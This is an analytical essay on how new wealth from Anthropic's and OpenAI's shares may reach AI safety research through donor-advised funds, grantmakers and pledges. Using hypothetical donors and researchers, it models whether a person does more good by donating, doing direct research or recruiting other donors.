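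### Political gifts

Small donors can give to election campaigns, but foundations may not, as Todd noted. These gifts support advocacy and pay for no research. The United States also caps what one person may give directly to a candidate for federal office. If the cap were $3,500, a billionaire could give a candidate only $3,500, while 1,000 people with ordinary salaries could together give $3.5 million. Wealthy donors can still spend without limit through independent groups.

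## Turning new AI wealth into research: grantmaking and advice to donors

Most of the money that donors gave to AI safety up to 2026 came from a fortune made at Facebook. Much of the next money may come from people who got rich building AI. They have promised to give far more to all causes combined than AI safety has ever received. But before that money can fund a researcher, someone has to turn shares into money a charity can spend, someone has to find and investigate a good project, and the project has to hire someone. Ruth might do more good by helping with one of these steps than by donating.

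### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026. According to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, the shares cost $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Donors got little cash from the sale itself, because the company sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares on offer and existing shareholders sold the rest. The listing matters to charities because founders and employees will be able to sell their shares to the public once the company's restrictions end.

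Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, which an Associated Press report carried by KSL valued at $112 billion at the offer price. Until they transfer the shares to a charity, they still own them and could delay giving or change their minds. The share price fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, and closed at $126.00 on 4 December, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a report for German investors. The pledge was therefore worth about $100 billion at the low and $170 billion nine days later. The difference is more than 14 times the total donors had given to AI safety by mid-2026, which 80,000 Hours guesses was under $5 billion.

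The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the offer price, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* describes the fund as a limited liability company that Anthropic will own outright. In October the plan still needed stockholders' approval, and Anthropic had not disclosed how it would govern the fund, who could receive money or when, so AI safety research may get none of the money. The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* reports that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, and that the company gave AI's effect on jobs as an example.

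Employees' gifts are further along. About half of the staff take part in a programme in which Anthropic matches the shares they donate with shares of its own. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* reports that, under the terms in the company's prospectus, anyone with an offer letter dated 17 May 2024 or later gets one matching share for each share donated. The three-to-one match that an employee described applies only to people who joined relatively early. Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense for matching the shares that employees donated in August 2026. The employees' own gifts were therefore worth between about $670 million, if every match was three-to-one, and about $2 billion, if every match was one-to-one. Together, employees and the company gave between $2.7 billion and $4 billion in a single round, at least two and a half times what Coefficient Giving planned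 to commit to AI in all of 2026.

Anthropic employees who pledge shares to charity also gain some influence over the company. thezvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that a special class of shares gives employees votes on certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged.

### From a share to a researcher

Helen, a hypothetical donor, joined Anthropic in 2025 and wants to give shares worth $1 million to AI safety research. The company's match would bring the total to $2 million, enough for nearly seventeen years of a researcher's work at $120,000 a year.

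Helen first has to wait, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Mint reports that staff could sell 10 per cent on the day of the listing and can sell another 35 per cent after the first quarterly results. After that, they must set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must then wait 60 days. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* says the largest single release, of up to 3 billion shares, will come by the 180th day after the prospectus, around the middle of May. If the price has fallen back to November's low by then, her $1 million will have shrunk to about $586,000.

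Helen must then choose between giving shares and giving cash. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, notes in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* that donors who give shares that have risen in value pay no tax on the gain. If Helen sold the shares first and paid 30 per cent tax on nearly the whole price, she would have about $700,000 to give, leaving aside any deductions, and the company would not match her gift.

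She will probably give the shares to a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which she can later recommend grants. She gets the tax benefit at once and cannot take the money back, but she can leave it there as long as she likes. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford who debated Berger for Asterisk, called these funds "a scandal". No law requires them to pay out a minimum each year, and the firms that run them earn fees on the money that stays in the accounts. Berger was less worried because he understood that they pay out about 20 per cent a year on average, compared with 5 per cent for a typical private foundation. Reich replied that the industry doesn't publish figures for individual funds, and that some people empty their accounts within a few years while others leave the money there for life.

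The average payout rate matters a lot if advanced AI may come soon. Without investment growth, a fund that pays out 20 per cent of its balance each year has a third of its money left after five years, while one that pays out 5 per cent has 77 per cent left.

Helen then needs a project to fund. She has a demanding job and doesn't know which research groups are good, so she might ask a professional grantmaker. 80,000 Hours describes how grantmakers work. They look for promising people at conferences and in new papers, publish requests for proposals (one request can bring in 500 projects), or think of an organisation that ought to exist and search for someone to found it. They then examine the plan, talk to the applicant's former colleagues and to independent experts, and decide whether to attach conditions, such as releasing more money when the group reaches a milestone. They rely less on calculation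 than grantmakers in some other fields, and more on judgement and on how similar grants turned out. One grantmaker said he looked for whatever might lead him to reject an application fastest, so that he didn't keep weak applicants waiting.

Finally, the organisation has to hire a researcher. If Helen's shares become available in mid-May 2027, and she takes three months to find an adviser, the investigation two months and the hiring six, the researcher starts in April 2028, about 17 months after the listing. The money may also never pay for research, because the share price may fall, Helen may forget about her fund or choose another cause, the grantmaker may find nothing good enough, or the organisation may fail to find a suitable researcher. If there is an 80 per cent chance of avoiding each of these five problems, on average only about a third of the money Helen means to give will pay for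 research.

### Money from OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI and owns about a quarter of it. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, that stake was worth $130 billion, and the foundation committed $25 billion to health research and technical work on "AI resilience", according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion* (Beaty, 2026) reports that the foundation promised in March to make $1 billion in grants over the following year, partly to soften the loss of jobs to AI.

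By May the stake was worth about $220 billion, so the promised grants came to less than half a per cent of it. Berger suspected that the foundation would eventually become a private foundation, which has to pay out 5 per cent a year, or $11 billion on a stake of that size. Reich warned that the foundation could legally meet its $1 billion promise by moving the money into a donor-advised fund, though Berger expected it to say that this wasn't permitted.

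OpenAI's employees have had fewer chances to give than Anthropic's. The company let them donate shares in 2021 and 2022 but not again until November 2025, about 18 months later than planned, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025). They had only a short time to decide how much to give, although the company advised them to consult a tax or financial adviser first. Some people who received six-figure share packages in 2019 could give millions. An employee of a private company can usually donate shares only when the company allows it, so even a keen employee may have to wait years to fulfil a promise to give.

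### A forecast of yearly giving

The best-known forecast of how much of this wealth will reach charities comes from Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe. In *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026), she added up three pools of money at May's valuations and assumed their owners would want to spend 10 per cent a year, which came to $37 billion. If both companies doubled in value and donors aimed for 15 per cent, she thought the figure could approach $100 billion. She called this napkin math and warned that the companies could run into trouble or that donors could spend far more slowly.

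Reich doubted Ransohoff's 10 per cent rate. He said that in earlier waves of new wealth, rich people gave away perhaps 1 or 1.5 per cent a year. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Ransohoff's applies to money set aside for charity. But the founders still own the shares they have pledged, so the lower rate may suit those shares better. The table uses the rate that seems to fit each pool best.

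| Pool | Ransohoff's estimate of assets | Yearly giving at 10 per cent | Alternative rate | Yearly giving at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion | $22 billion | 5 per cent, as for a private foundation | $11 billion |
| Anthropic's founders | $90 billion | $9 billion | 1.5 per cent, as for rich people in the past | $1.4 billion |
| Anthropic employees' donor-advised funds | $60 billion | $6 billion | 20 per cent, the average for such funds | $12 billion |
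| Total | $370 billion | $37 billion | | about $24 billion |

If the OpenAI Foundation kept giving only $1 billion a year, the last total would fall to about $14 billion. The employees' $60 billion is also mostly a guess about the future, since August's gifts and matches totaled at most $4 billion.

Berger's figure of about $40 billion a year does little to confirm the forecast because, as TNW points out, he was essentially restating Ransohoff's model, and his organisation is the largest expected beneficiary. In *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, an article for the Mulago Foundation, Hughes-Smith (2026) would not "bet the farm" on Ransohoff's numbers, given earlier billionaires' record of keeping their promises to give, but still expects a lot of new money.

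Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety. One per cent of $37 billion a year would be $370 million a year, roughly a third of what Coefficient alone planned to commit in 2026. Ten per cent would be $3.7 billion a year, and the field would receive more in two years than it has in its whole history. 80,000 Hours says that hundreds of people at the two companies are concerned about AI safety, and Berger expects historically large increases in giving to it. But charities for the global poor and for animals are preparing for the same donors, and the US Treasury secretary has said that one Anthropic co-founder will give to a government savings programme for children. More than half of Ransohoff's $370 billion belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, whose priorities include health and jobs.

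### Whether grantmakers are now the limit

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser thought the Singularity Institute was mainly short of money. Now a managing director at Coefficient, he thinks the field is short of people to give the money away. 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would likely direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that person, he says, the money would usually "just sit in an account for another year".

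If he is right, the hire changes when the money goes out, which is worth much less than the money itself. A rough formula for one year's work is

value of the hire = money moved × quality of the grants × (1 − (1 − d)ᵀ)

Quality is how good the new grants are relative to the funder's usual ones, d is the share of a dollar's value lost with each year of delay, after allowing for investment returns, and T is the number of years the money would otherwise have waited. Suppose the hire moves $30 million to projects half as good as usual, and d is 10 per cent. If the money would have waited one year, the hire does as much good as $1.5 million of the funder's usual grants. If it would have waited five years, the figure is $6.1 million. If it would have come too late to be useful, the figure is $15 million.

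A delay of one year is probably too short. If Coefficient is just as short of staff next year, the same people will have to spend time on the money left over from this year, and something else will have to wait. T should be the time until the funder catches up, which could be many years if new money keeps arriving faster than the funder can hire.

The loss from waiting may also be smaller than 10 per cent, or even negative, because some of the money waiting in accounts has grown a great deal. Investors paid the equivalent of $5.61 for an Anthropic share in March 2025, according to Protos, so a donor who bought then and held until 4 December 2026 had about 22 times as much to give. Nobody can count on that happening again, since another rise of that size would value the company at about $37 trillion.

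80,000 Hours concedes that projects which others have passed over may be weak. Suppose a grantmaker correctly judges four out of five good projects and four out of five bad ones. Among 100 new proposals, of which 60 are good, she approves 48 good ones and 8 bad ones, so 86 per cent of her grants are sound. Among 100 that other funders have declined, of which only 20 are good, she approves 16 good ones and 16 bad ones, so half of her grants are mistakes even though she is just as careful. A new grantmaker therefore adds most by finding projects that nobody has yet considered, for instance by persuading a researcher to start one. Julian Hazell did something like this at Coefficient when he suggested that a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, start a fellowship. The institute had already thought of the idea, but his advice and grant led it to go ahead.

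A funder with too much money and too few staff can give more to groups it already knows, since a renewal takes far less work per dollar than a grant to a new organisation. This happens to some extent, as with the $70 million for Redwood Research, but a group may not want to depend so heavily on one funder, or may already have funded its best ideas. The funder could also pass money to smaller grantmakers. If it trusted grantmaking.ai's reviewers, for instance, it could have paid for the 58 applications they endorsed but couldn't fund, without hiring anyone. So part of the problem is that there are too few people whose judgement the large funders trust. 80,000 Hours says these funders struggle to hire because their standards are high.

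Everyone making the claim has some interest in it. Muehlhauser was recruiting when he made it. Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, whose article discloses that its writer used to work at Coefficient. Even so, the most pessimistic of the three results above, $1.5 million, is 25 times Ruth's yearly donation. If Coefficient could have hired someone else who would have moved $25 million that year, Ruth would add only $5 million, and the result would fall to $250,000. That is still about four times what she could give, but even the entry-level jobs are hard to get.

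### Advising someone who already means to give

Helen has already decided to give, so an adviser can't claim her $2 million in the way that a recruiter might claim a gift that would never have happened. The adviser can only change where the money goes and how soon:

gain from advice = gift × (q₁ × s₁ − q₀ × s₀)

Here q is how much good a dollar does at its recipient compared with the best recipient the adviser knows, and s is the share of the dollar's value that remains after the delay. The 1 means with advice and the 0 means without it.

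Suppose that Helen, left to herself, would wait three years and then choose groups that do half as much good per dollar as the best. With advice, she gives after one year to groups that do 80 per cent as much. If each year of delay again costs 10 per cent, the gain is

$2,000,000 × (0.8 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.729) ≈ $711,000

An adviser who claimed the whole $2 million would overstate their impact almost threefold. Better recipients alone would have added about $437,000 and an earlier gift alone about $171,000, so in this case the choice of recipients matters more than the timing. If there was an even chance that Helen would have found equally good advice elsewhere, the adviser should count only half of the $711,000.

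Persuading a colleague of Helen's to give the same sum, which the colleague would otherwise have kept, would gain $1.44 million. Advising Helen is worth about half as much per dollar given, but she needs no persuading. An adviser who can help three people like her in the time it takes to persuade one new donor does more good by advising. But bad advice can easily do harm. If the adviser hurried Helen into supporting groups that do only 40 per cent as much good as the best, the result would be slightly worse than if she had waited three years and chosen for herself.

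Reich thinks that rich people in Silicon Valley want to give very effectively, to give everything away in their lifetimes and to avoid employing a large staff. He says they can usually have only two of these, unless they give through an organisation that already has the staff, such as Coefficient. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that Coefficient invites donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year, and it names Longview Philanthropy and the Effective Institutions Project as alternatives. It also names the Astralis Foundation, which accepts no money from employees of major AI companies.

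Berger expects new donors to defer to organisations like his to some extent, but well under half the time. That may be a good thing, because an adviser who also runs a fund has a reason to recommend it, and if hundreds of employees follow the same adviser, they all make the same mistakes.

Ruth would probably find it hard to advise such donors as a stranger. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity that funds research on wild animal welfare, told the Associated Press that anyone who can get a future billionaire's email address or phone number will be asking for money. He thought his contacts with professional advisers might matter more than the couple of Anthropic employees he had met. A friend or former colleague of someone like Helen has an advantage that expertise in grantmaking can't easily replace.

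### Giving before the new money arrives

In December 2025, according to Transformer, the former Google engineer Jeff Kaufman reasoned that if a lot of money is about to reach the charities a donor cares about, the donor's money does more good now than it will afterwards. He said he would probably give early himself. Kaufman also directs SecureBio Detection, a biosecurity project that might benefit from early gifts.

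Suppose there is an even chance that funding for Ruth's favourite kind of research doubles next year. With logarithmic returns, a dollar would then do half as much good. If she waits and earns 5 per cent on her savings, each dollar she could have given today does an expected

1.05 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.79

as much good as it would today. Giving now is about 27 per cent better. If the chance of a doubling is only one in ten, the two options are almost equal, so the argument depends on the new money going to her kind of research. Someone who supports a group that AI-company donors avoid has little reason to hurry.

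The argument also depends on whether the group can use money early. A group with two years' savings that expects large gifts in 2027 can spend its savings now, so Ruth's early $60,000 may only leave it with $60,000 more when money is plentiful. Her gift does more for a group with no savings, which might otherwise have to turn down a good researcher this winter. Later dollars may also do as much good as early ones if the new money first pays to train managers and find founders, so that the number of good projects grows as fast as the funding.

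Kaufman's advice to give early has held up reasonably well so far, though partly for a different reason. A year after he gave it, most Anthropic employees still can't sell or give away most of their shares. But a donated dollar may have lost about a third of its value during 2026, because Coefficient and other foundations gave so much more. A donor who followed his advice would have gained even if Anthropic had never listed.

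Recipients have to consider what happens if the new money stops. Kaufman thinks they face less risk than the charities that relied on FTX, because nobody could reclaim gifts of legitimately earned shares, even if the AI industry collapsed. That protects past gifts, but a group that hired twenty people expecting more would still have to dismiss them if the share price fell far enough.

### Research paid for by the companies it studies

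Some of the nonprofits that may receive this money test AI models, check companies' safety claims or argue for stricter laws. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy and recommended that AI companies pay independent bodies to review their claims. Under the policy, these reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. According to Transformer, Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision and is married to an Anthropic co-founder, has noted that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of nonprofits that might do such reviews.

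A reviewer that keeps donated shares has a financial interest in their price. If it holds $10 million of Anthropic stock and publishes a finding that lowers the price by 5 per cent, it loses $500,000. It can end this conflict of interest by selling the shares as soon as it is allowed to. Dependence on future gifts is harder to remove. If a third of its budget comes from Anthropic employees, its staff may hesitate to publish something that would anger those donors or make them poorer, even if the donors have never asked for anything.

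The money can also change the field without influencing anyone's conclusions. Suppose independent donors give $1 billion a year, a tenth of it to groups that want AI development to stop or slow down. If donors from AI companies add $3 billion and give nothing to such groups, the groups' share of funding falls from 10 per cent to 2.5 per cent. The groups have lost no money, but they compete for staff and attention with organisations that have far more money. PauseAI, Evitable and MIRI, which are critical of the companies, are unlikely to receive much from sales of Anthropic shares, according to Transformer. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, was an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson told the New York Times that he and his wife had moved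 the stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not personally profit from it.

Employees' donations need not favour their employer. Some of those who signed the July 2026 letter on slowing automated AI development may want to fund outside critics. A personal gift from an employee is also more independent than a grant from the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company will own. The OpenAI Foundation raises a similar problem. When OpenAI reorganised, the boards of the foundation and the company had the same members except for one person, so a group that studies OpenAI with the foundation's money would depend on people who also direct the company.

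Recipients can partly protect themselves by limiting the share of their budget that comes from people connected with any one company, asking for several years' money in advance, and publishing the names of their donors. These steps are easier for a group that has other supporters, but there are few of those. Even Transformer, which has reported on the problem, discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

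## Which route wins, and under what conditions

A donor, a researcher and a recruiter each produce something different, so comparing them requires a common unit. A convenient one is a dollar given to a typical marginal project, meaning a project that would get funding if the field had slightly more money. In this unit, a year on each route is worth

donating = D × q

direct work = c × W

recruiting = n × g × s × r × T

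D is the yearly donation, and q is how good the chosen recipient is compared with the typical marginal project. W is what a year of a suitable worker's time is worth in donations, on top of salary, and c is the share of that work that would not have happened otherwise. The recruiter persuades n people, who each give g dollars a year for T years. The share of that money they would not have given otherwise is s, and r is the quality of their recipients on the same scale as q. Any harm done by the donor's job is subtracted from the first line.

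### The break-even points

Direct work beats donating when c × W is larger than D × q. For a typical marginal project, q is 1, so a donor would need to give c × W a year to match a direct job.

| Value of a suitable worker | Donation needed if 10 per cent of the work is extra | If 50 per cent is extra | If 90 per cent is extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 a year | $4,000 | $20,000 | $36,000 |
| $150,000 a year | $15,000 | $75,000 | $135,000 |
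| $400,000 a year | $40,000 | $200,000 | $360,000 |
| $1,000,000 a year | $100,000 | $500,000 | $900,000 |

The values of $40,000 and $400,000 come from the money-and-people model, for a field with 100 workers and either $4 million or $40 million. The other two are the 2018 survey's medians for junior and senior hires, spread over three years. The survey answers may already account for the person who would otherwise have been hired. If so, the last column fits them best.

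For late 2026, a plausible guess is that $400,000 a year in donations is available for each worker who depends on them. Coefficient Giving's planned $1 billion, divided among the 1,100 workers counted in 2025, comes to about $900,000 each, or $450,000 a year if the average commitment lasts two years. The workforce has grown since that count, which lowers the figure. But companies and governments pay many workers, which raises the donated money available for each of the others.

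The more good a donor's money does, the more direct work must achieve to beat earning to give. thezvi (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, advises donors to back good projects that other funders don't know about, because the best of the obvious ones probably have money already. If Ruth finds a project three times as good as the typical marginal one, her $60,000 counts as $180,000. An employer's match can have a similar effect, and Tomasik points readers to a list of employers that match very large donations.

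Ruth could replace her $60,000 a year by recruiting 16 donors, if each gave the $3,851 a year that Giving What We Can assumes for a new pledger, would otherwise have given nothing, and kept giving for as long as she would have. Real recruits often stop giving, or would have given anyway. Giving What We Can allows for this when it values a new pledge at $15,000, so Ruth would need four new pledges to make up for each year she didn't donate. If only a tenth of the money reached work on long-term risks, she would need 40. The charity gained about 29 pledges in 2025 for each $60,000 it spent, though some of that spending went on keeping existing pledgers.

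### Three people under scarce and abundant funding

Suppose Ruth turns out to be a strong researcher and still has the research nonprofit's offer. Half of her work there would not have happened without her, as in the example with Omar, Lena and Tom.

Gareth is a senior engineer who donates $100,000 a year. He would like to do safety research but has only a 10 per cent chance of an offer. If an organisation hired him, 40 per cent of his work would be work that would not otherwise get done.

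Denise works in private banking and donates $50,000 a year. She could run operations for a research group, where a quarter of her work would be extra. She also has rich friends. In a year she could persuade two of them to give $200,000 a year each for five years. Only 14 per cent of that money would be extra, the share Whitfield found for major pledgers, and the recipients would do half as much good per dollar as a typical marginal project. Her recruiting is therefore worth

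2 × $200,000 × 0.14 × 0.5 × 5 = $140,000

Ruth and Gareth don't know anyone rich, so a year of recruiting would bring each of them five ordinary pledges, worth about $24,000 in the earlier example. In the table, a suitable worker is worth $40,000 a year when funding is scarce, as in 2012, and $400,000 when it is abundant, as in late 2026.

| Person and funding | Donating | Direct work | Recruiting | Best route | What would change the verdict |
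|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, scarce | $60,000 | $20,000 | $24,000 | Donating | A worker being worth more than $120,000 |
| Ruth, abundant | $60,000 | $200,000 | $24,000 | Direct work | Less than 15 per cent of her work being extra |
| Gareth, scarce | $100,000 | $16,000 if hired | $24,000 | Donating | An offer, and a worker being worth more than $250,000 |
| Gareth, abundant | $100,000 | $160,000 if hired | $24,000 | Donating while he applies | An offer |
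| Denise, scarce | $50,000 | $10,000 | $140,000 | Recruiting | Less than 5 per cent of the gifts being extra |
| Denise, abundant | $50,000 | $100,000 | $140,000 | Recruiting | Less than 10 per cent of the gifts being extra |

The figures can be compared within a row, but not between rows with scarce and abundant funding, because a dollar does about three times as much good when funding is scarce. Ruth donates $60,000 in both of her rows, but her donation pays for much more valuable research in the first.

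More funding favors direct work over both donating and recruiting donors, because it lowers the value of each extra dollar. It doesn't affect the choice between donating and recruiting if the money from both would arrive at the same time. Denise's friends, however, would give over five years. If the value of a donated dollar fell by a third every year, as it may have done in 2026, their gifts would be worth only about $73,000 in this year's dollars, and she should take the operations job. More funding may also reduce the share of the gifts that wouldn't have happened without her, because dozens of other people are now asking the same rich people for money.

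### Published estimates of the same choice

Most published calculations estimate the value of a career in AI safety without comparing it with donations to AI safety. Taylor's *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* (2022) assumed, for some scenarios, a 10 per cent chance that researchers would avert a disaster, and divided that chance by the expected number of researchers. A commenter objected that this gives the average researcher's effect, while someone deciding whether to join needs to know the effect of one additional researcher. The commenter suggested assuming instead that each doubling of the field's total effort removes 5 to 10 per cent of the remaining risk.

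The correction is small. With 1,000 researchers, Taylor's method credits each with removing one part in 10,000 of the risk. If effort is measured by headcount, one more researcher adds about 0.0014 of a doubling, which removes between 0.7 and 1.4 parts in 10,000. Taylor added a correction to the spreadsheet. Taylor was comparing AI safety with an ordinary academic career, and told another commenter that the estimate did not compare it with other valuable careers.

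The best-known recent attempt is *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania who was also considering founding companies and donating the proceeds. The student tried to choose sceptical inputs:

| Input | Value used |
|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.75 per cent |
| Risk removed by each doubling of total research | 5 per cent |
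| Working years before AI can do most of what people do | 3.6, after graduating in 2029 |
| Productivity compared with the average researcher | 30 per cent for two years, then 70 per cent |
| Share of the student's work that would be extra | 30 per cent |
| People at stake, including future generations | about 90 billion |
| Cost of saving a life through GiveWell's top charities | $4,000 |

Because of the low productivity, the student's career amounts to about 1.7 years of average research, out of roughly 15,000 years for the whole field. By the calculator's estimate, this is worth as much as donating $13.6 million to GiveWell's charities. The student then reduced the value of those donations by about a quarter, reasoning that if AI soon ended poverty, many of the same children would have been saved anyway. To match the career, a donor would therefore have to give $18.4 million over the 3.6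 years, or $5.1 million a year.

Hardly any founder could expect to give that much, so the post seems to settle the question in favour of research. One reader said it had moved them towards doing safety research rather than donating to the field. Another pointed out that the post made its comparison with GiveWell's charities. The student explained that the post was meant for people who accept the case for global health but doubt the case for AI safety.

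The figure is very different for someone who would donate to AI safety. If $120,000 pays for a researcher who adds as much as the student would, a founder could match the student's career by giving $120,000 a year to AI safety, about a fortieth of $5.1 million. Nearly all of the $5.1 million therefore reflects how much more value the model assigns to AI safety than to global health, so the figure is of little help in deciding whether to work or donate.

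The inputs were also unreliable. The student had attributed the 0.75 per cent to the forecasting group Samotsvety, but one of its members wrote that the group's estimate was 25 per cent. Correcting that figure alone would multiply the result by 33, to about $170 million a year. The student had used an AI model to find sources and help with the calculations, and could not say where the lower number came from. In May 2026 the student added a notice that other numbers were probably wrong too, and now endorses the post only as a way to show what sceptical assumptions imply. The Samotsvety member thought the argument still held, since the group's actual estimate made safety work look better.

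A commenter also objected that much past safety research had made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. The student suggested modelling this as a 90 per cent chance that doubling the staff lowers the risk by 10 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. The expected reduction is then 8 per cent instead of 10. At even odds it would be zero. This doubt matters less to the choice between routes than it may seem, because a donor who funds harmful research also does harm. It does favour whichever route lets a person choose projects more carefully.

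Other estimates convert researchers into dollars directly. *Quant model for AI safety donations* divides a researcher's effect by a cost per researcher, so if someone who costs $1 million lowers existential risk by one in a million, a dollar lowers it by one in a trillion. The published conversion figures it lists include $1.8 million for a MIRI researcher's whole career and about $100,000 for a year of a worker's time. These figures look like costs, and converting at cost assumes that a worker adds exactly as much as their salary would buy. Ruth wants to find out whether that is true.

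*Altruism and Occupational Choice* (Morduch and Szafarz, 2019) presents a theoretical model of a worker who wants to do as much as she can for one nonprofit but also needs a decent living. Suppose she needs $55,000 a year and would do $25,000 more good at the nonprofit than an ordinary employee on the same pay. If her best outside offer is $65,000, she can donate only $10,000 and helps more by working at the nonprofit. If the offer is $100,000, she can donate $45,000 and helps more by taking it. Tax aside, the choice depends on the gap between her outside salary and her living costs.

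The model also includes "warm glow", the pleasure people get from doing good themselves. Warm glow draws workers to the nonprofit, which helps the nonprofit when those workers have little to donate, but when they could donate a lot, the nonprofit may lose more in donations than it gains from their work.

### The disagreement about what most people should do

*Have we forgotten about earning to give*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most people should become good at something well paid and donate. The writer had met many people at a conference who wanted jobs in effective altruism and doubted that they were unusually good at those jobs. In the post's example, a technology worker in London who spends 45,000 a year can donate 10,000 from take-home pay of 55,000, or 55,000 from take-home pay of 100,000. The donation grows more than fivefold while pay less than doubles. This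 line of argument goes back to MacAskill, who described charity as "people-rich but money-poor", as quoted in Sinick's *Earning to give vs altruistic career choice revisited*.

80,000 Hours (2015) held that, among people already in the effective altruism movement who would be happy doing other things, only a small proportion should earn to give in the long term. It also thought that far too few altruistic people outside the movement seriously considered earning to give.

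Both camps can be right about most people. If direct work wins for anyone who can get it, but only one applicant in twenty gets an offer, then most applicants will do more good by donating. The earning-to-give post concedes in a footnote that AI safety is something of an exception, because it needs very good people in a way that money can't fix. The camps still disagree about how much a worker is worth and how many current donors could get a useful job if they tried.

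Some advocates of donating argue that even people who work for effective organisations do most of their good through their donations. Suppose a worker earns $120,000 a year and is 10 per cent better than the next candidate, at an organisation that does a hundredth as much good per dollar as the best one. If her work is worth her salary, taking the job does as much good each year as donating $120 to the best organisation ($120,000 × 0.1 ÷ 100). Donating a tenth of her salary to that organisation would give it $12,000, which does a hundred times as much good.

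That is a good argument for someone at a mediocre charity, but it fails if she already works at the best organisation, where her work and her gift would each add $12,000. It also assumes that a worker is worth exactly her salary. Ruth's work in the abundant field adds $200,000 a year. If she earned the same salary and gave away a tenth of it, her job would do about 17 times as much good as her donation.

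Some groups still lack money even though the field as a whole has plenty. Forethought, a research organisation, asked for $3.9 million in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025). It said it had a strong pool of candidates but might be unable to hire as many as it thought best. A good applicant to such a group mostly displaces another good applicant, while a donation may create a post. For that group, Ruth should use the table's rows for scarce funding, however much money the field has in total.

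### Comparative advantage within a group

The calculations so far assume that nobody else changes what they do, except the people Ruth displaces. A group can do better by coordinating. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* gives an example with 30 people like Carlie and 30 like Dave. Each can do direct work or earn money to pay for it, and each direct worker costs $2.

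| Type of person | Value produced in direct work | Donation when earning |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 3 | $4 |
| Dave | 1 | $2 |

The Daves should earn and the Carlies should do direct work, even though the Carlies earn twice as much. If all the Daves earn, their $60 pays for all the Carlies, who produce 90 units of value. If 20 Carlies earn instead, their $80 pays for the other 40 people, who produce only 60. This is because a Carlie who does direct work produces 0.75 units for each dollar she gives up in earnings, while a Dave produces 0.5.

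When 80,000 Hours was new, Benjamin Todd and a colleague called Matt were each considering whether to run the charity or earn money to fund it and similar groups. They thought Todd would run it better and Matt could earn more, so Todd became chief executive and Matt earned to give. 80,000 Hours notes that Todd, considered alone, might have done more good by earning to give.

This kind of reasoning works only if other people respond. If the Daves insist on doing direct work, some of the Carlies will have to earn. Companies respond to prices, but salaries in AI safety don't reliably show where someone would do the most good, so people have to rely on surveys, conversations and the advice of hiring managers. Todd and Matt could simply talk to each other, but Ruth doesn't know most of the people who might take her place.

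She may also compare herself with the wrong people. The forum post *Comparative advantage in the talent market* describes someone whose friends all start new projects and are better at it. That person may conclude that they should do something else, even though they would still be one of the best founders in the whole movement. Gareth could make the opposite mistake if he were the most capable safety enthusiast in an office where nobody else had tried the research.

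Thinking about the group also corrects a misuse of replaceability. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* warns that people may avoid important jobs because someone else would take them. If everyone reasoned like that, the best candidates would leave the best posts to others. It adds that a donor who fills a gap that other donors would have filled later frees those donors' money and saves the organisation's leaders time on fundraising.

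### Combining routes and changing later

Many people can add part of one route to another without giving up much. If Gareth keeps donating $100,000 and persuades one colleague over lunch to give $20,000 a year for five years, half of which the colleague wouldn't have given otherwise, he adds $50,000 in donations without reducing his own. 80,000 Hours' *Why Earning to Give is often not the best option* notes that a high-earning job often also provides a platform for promoting good causes. A more extreme example is the forum post *I make several million dollars per year and have hundreds of thousands of followers*, which asks how to use both the income and the audience against the threat from AI. For someone in that position, a public appeal takes little time away from earning.

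A researcher's donations usually add much less than her research. If Ruth takes the research job at $120,000 and gives a tenth, she adds $12,000 to the $200,000 that her work is worth. She should not let choosing where to donate take even a few hours a week from her research. If she earns to give instead, those hours may be well spent, because the choice of recipient then determines most of her impact.

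Combining routes works badly when each needs full attention. An engineer who halves her hours to do research may miss the promotion that would have doubled her donations, and may not find a research group willing to take her part-time.

Ruth's best route changes when funding becomes abundant, and that could easily happen during a career. If she earns to give, she builds savings she can live on while she retrains, but her research skills fade and a family may come to depend on her salary. If she does research, she learns which groups are good, which would make her a better donor later, though she saves less and may return to industry at a lower grade. A recruiter's contacts remain useful on either of the other routes.

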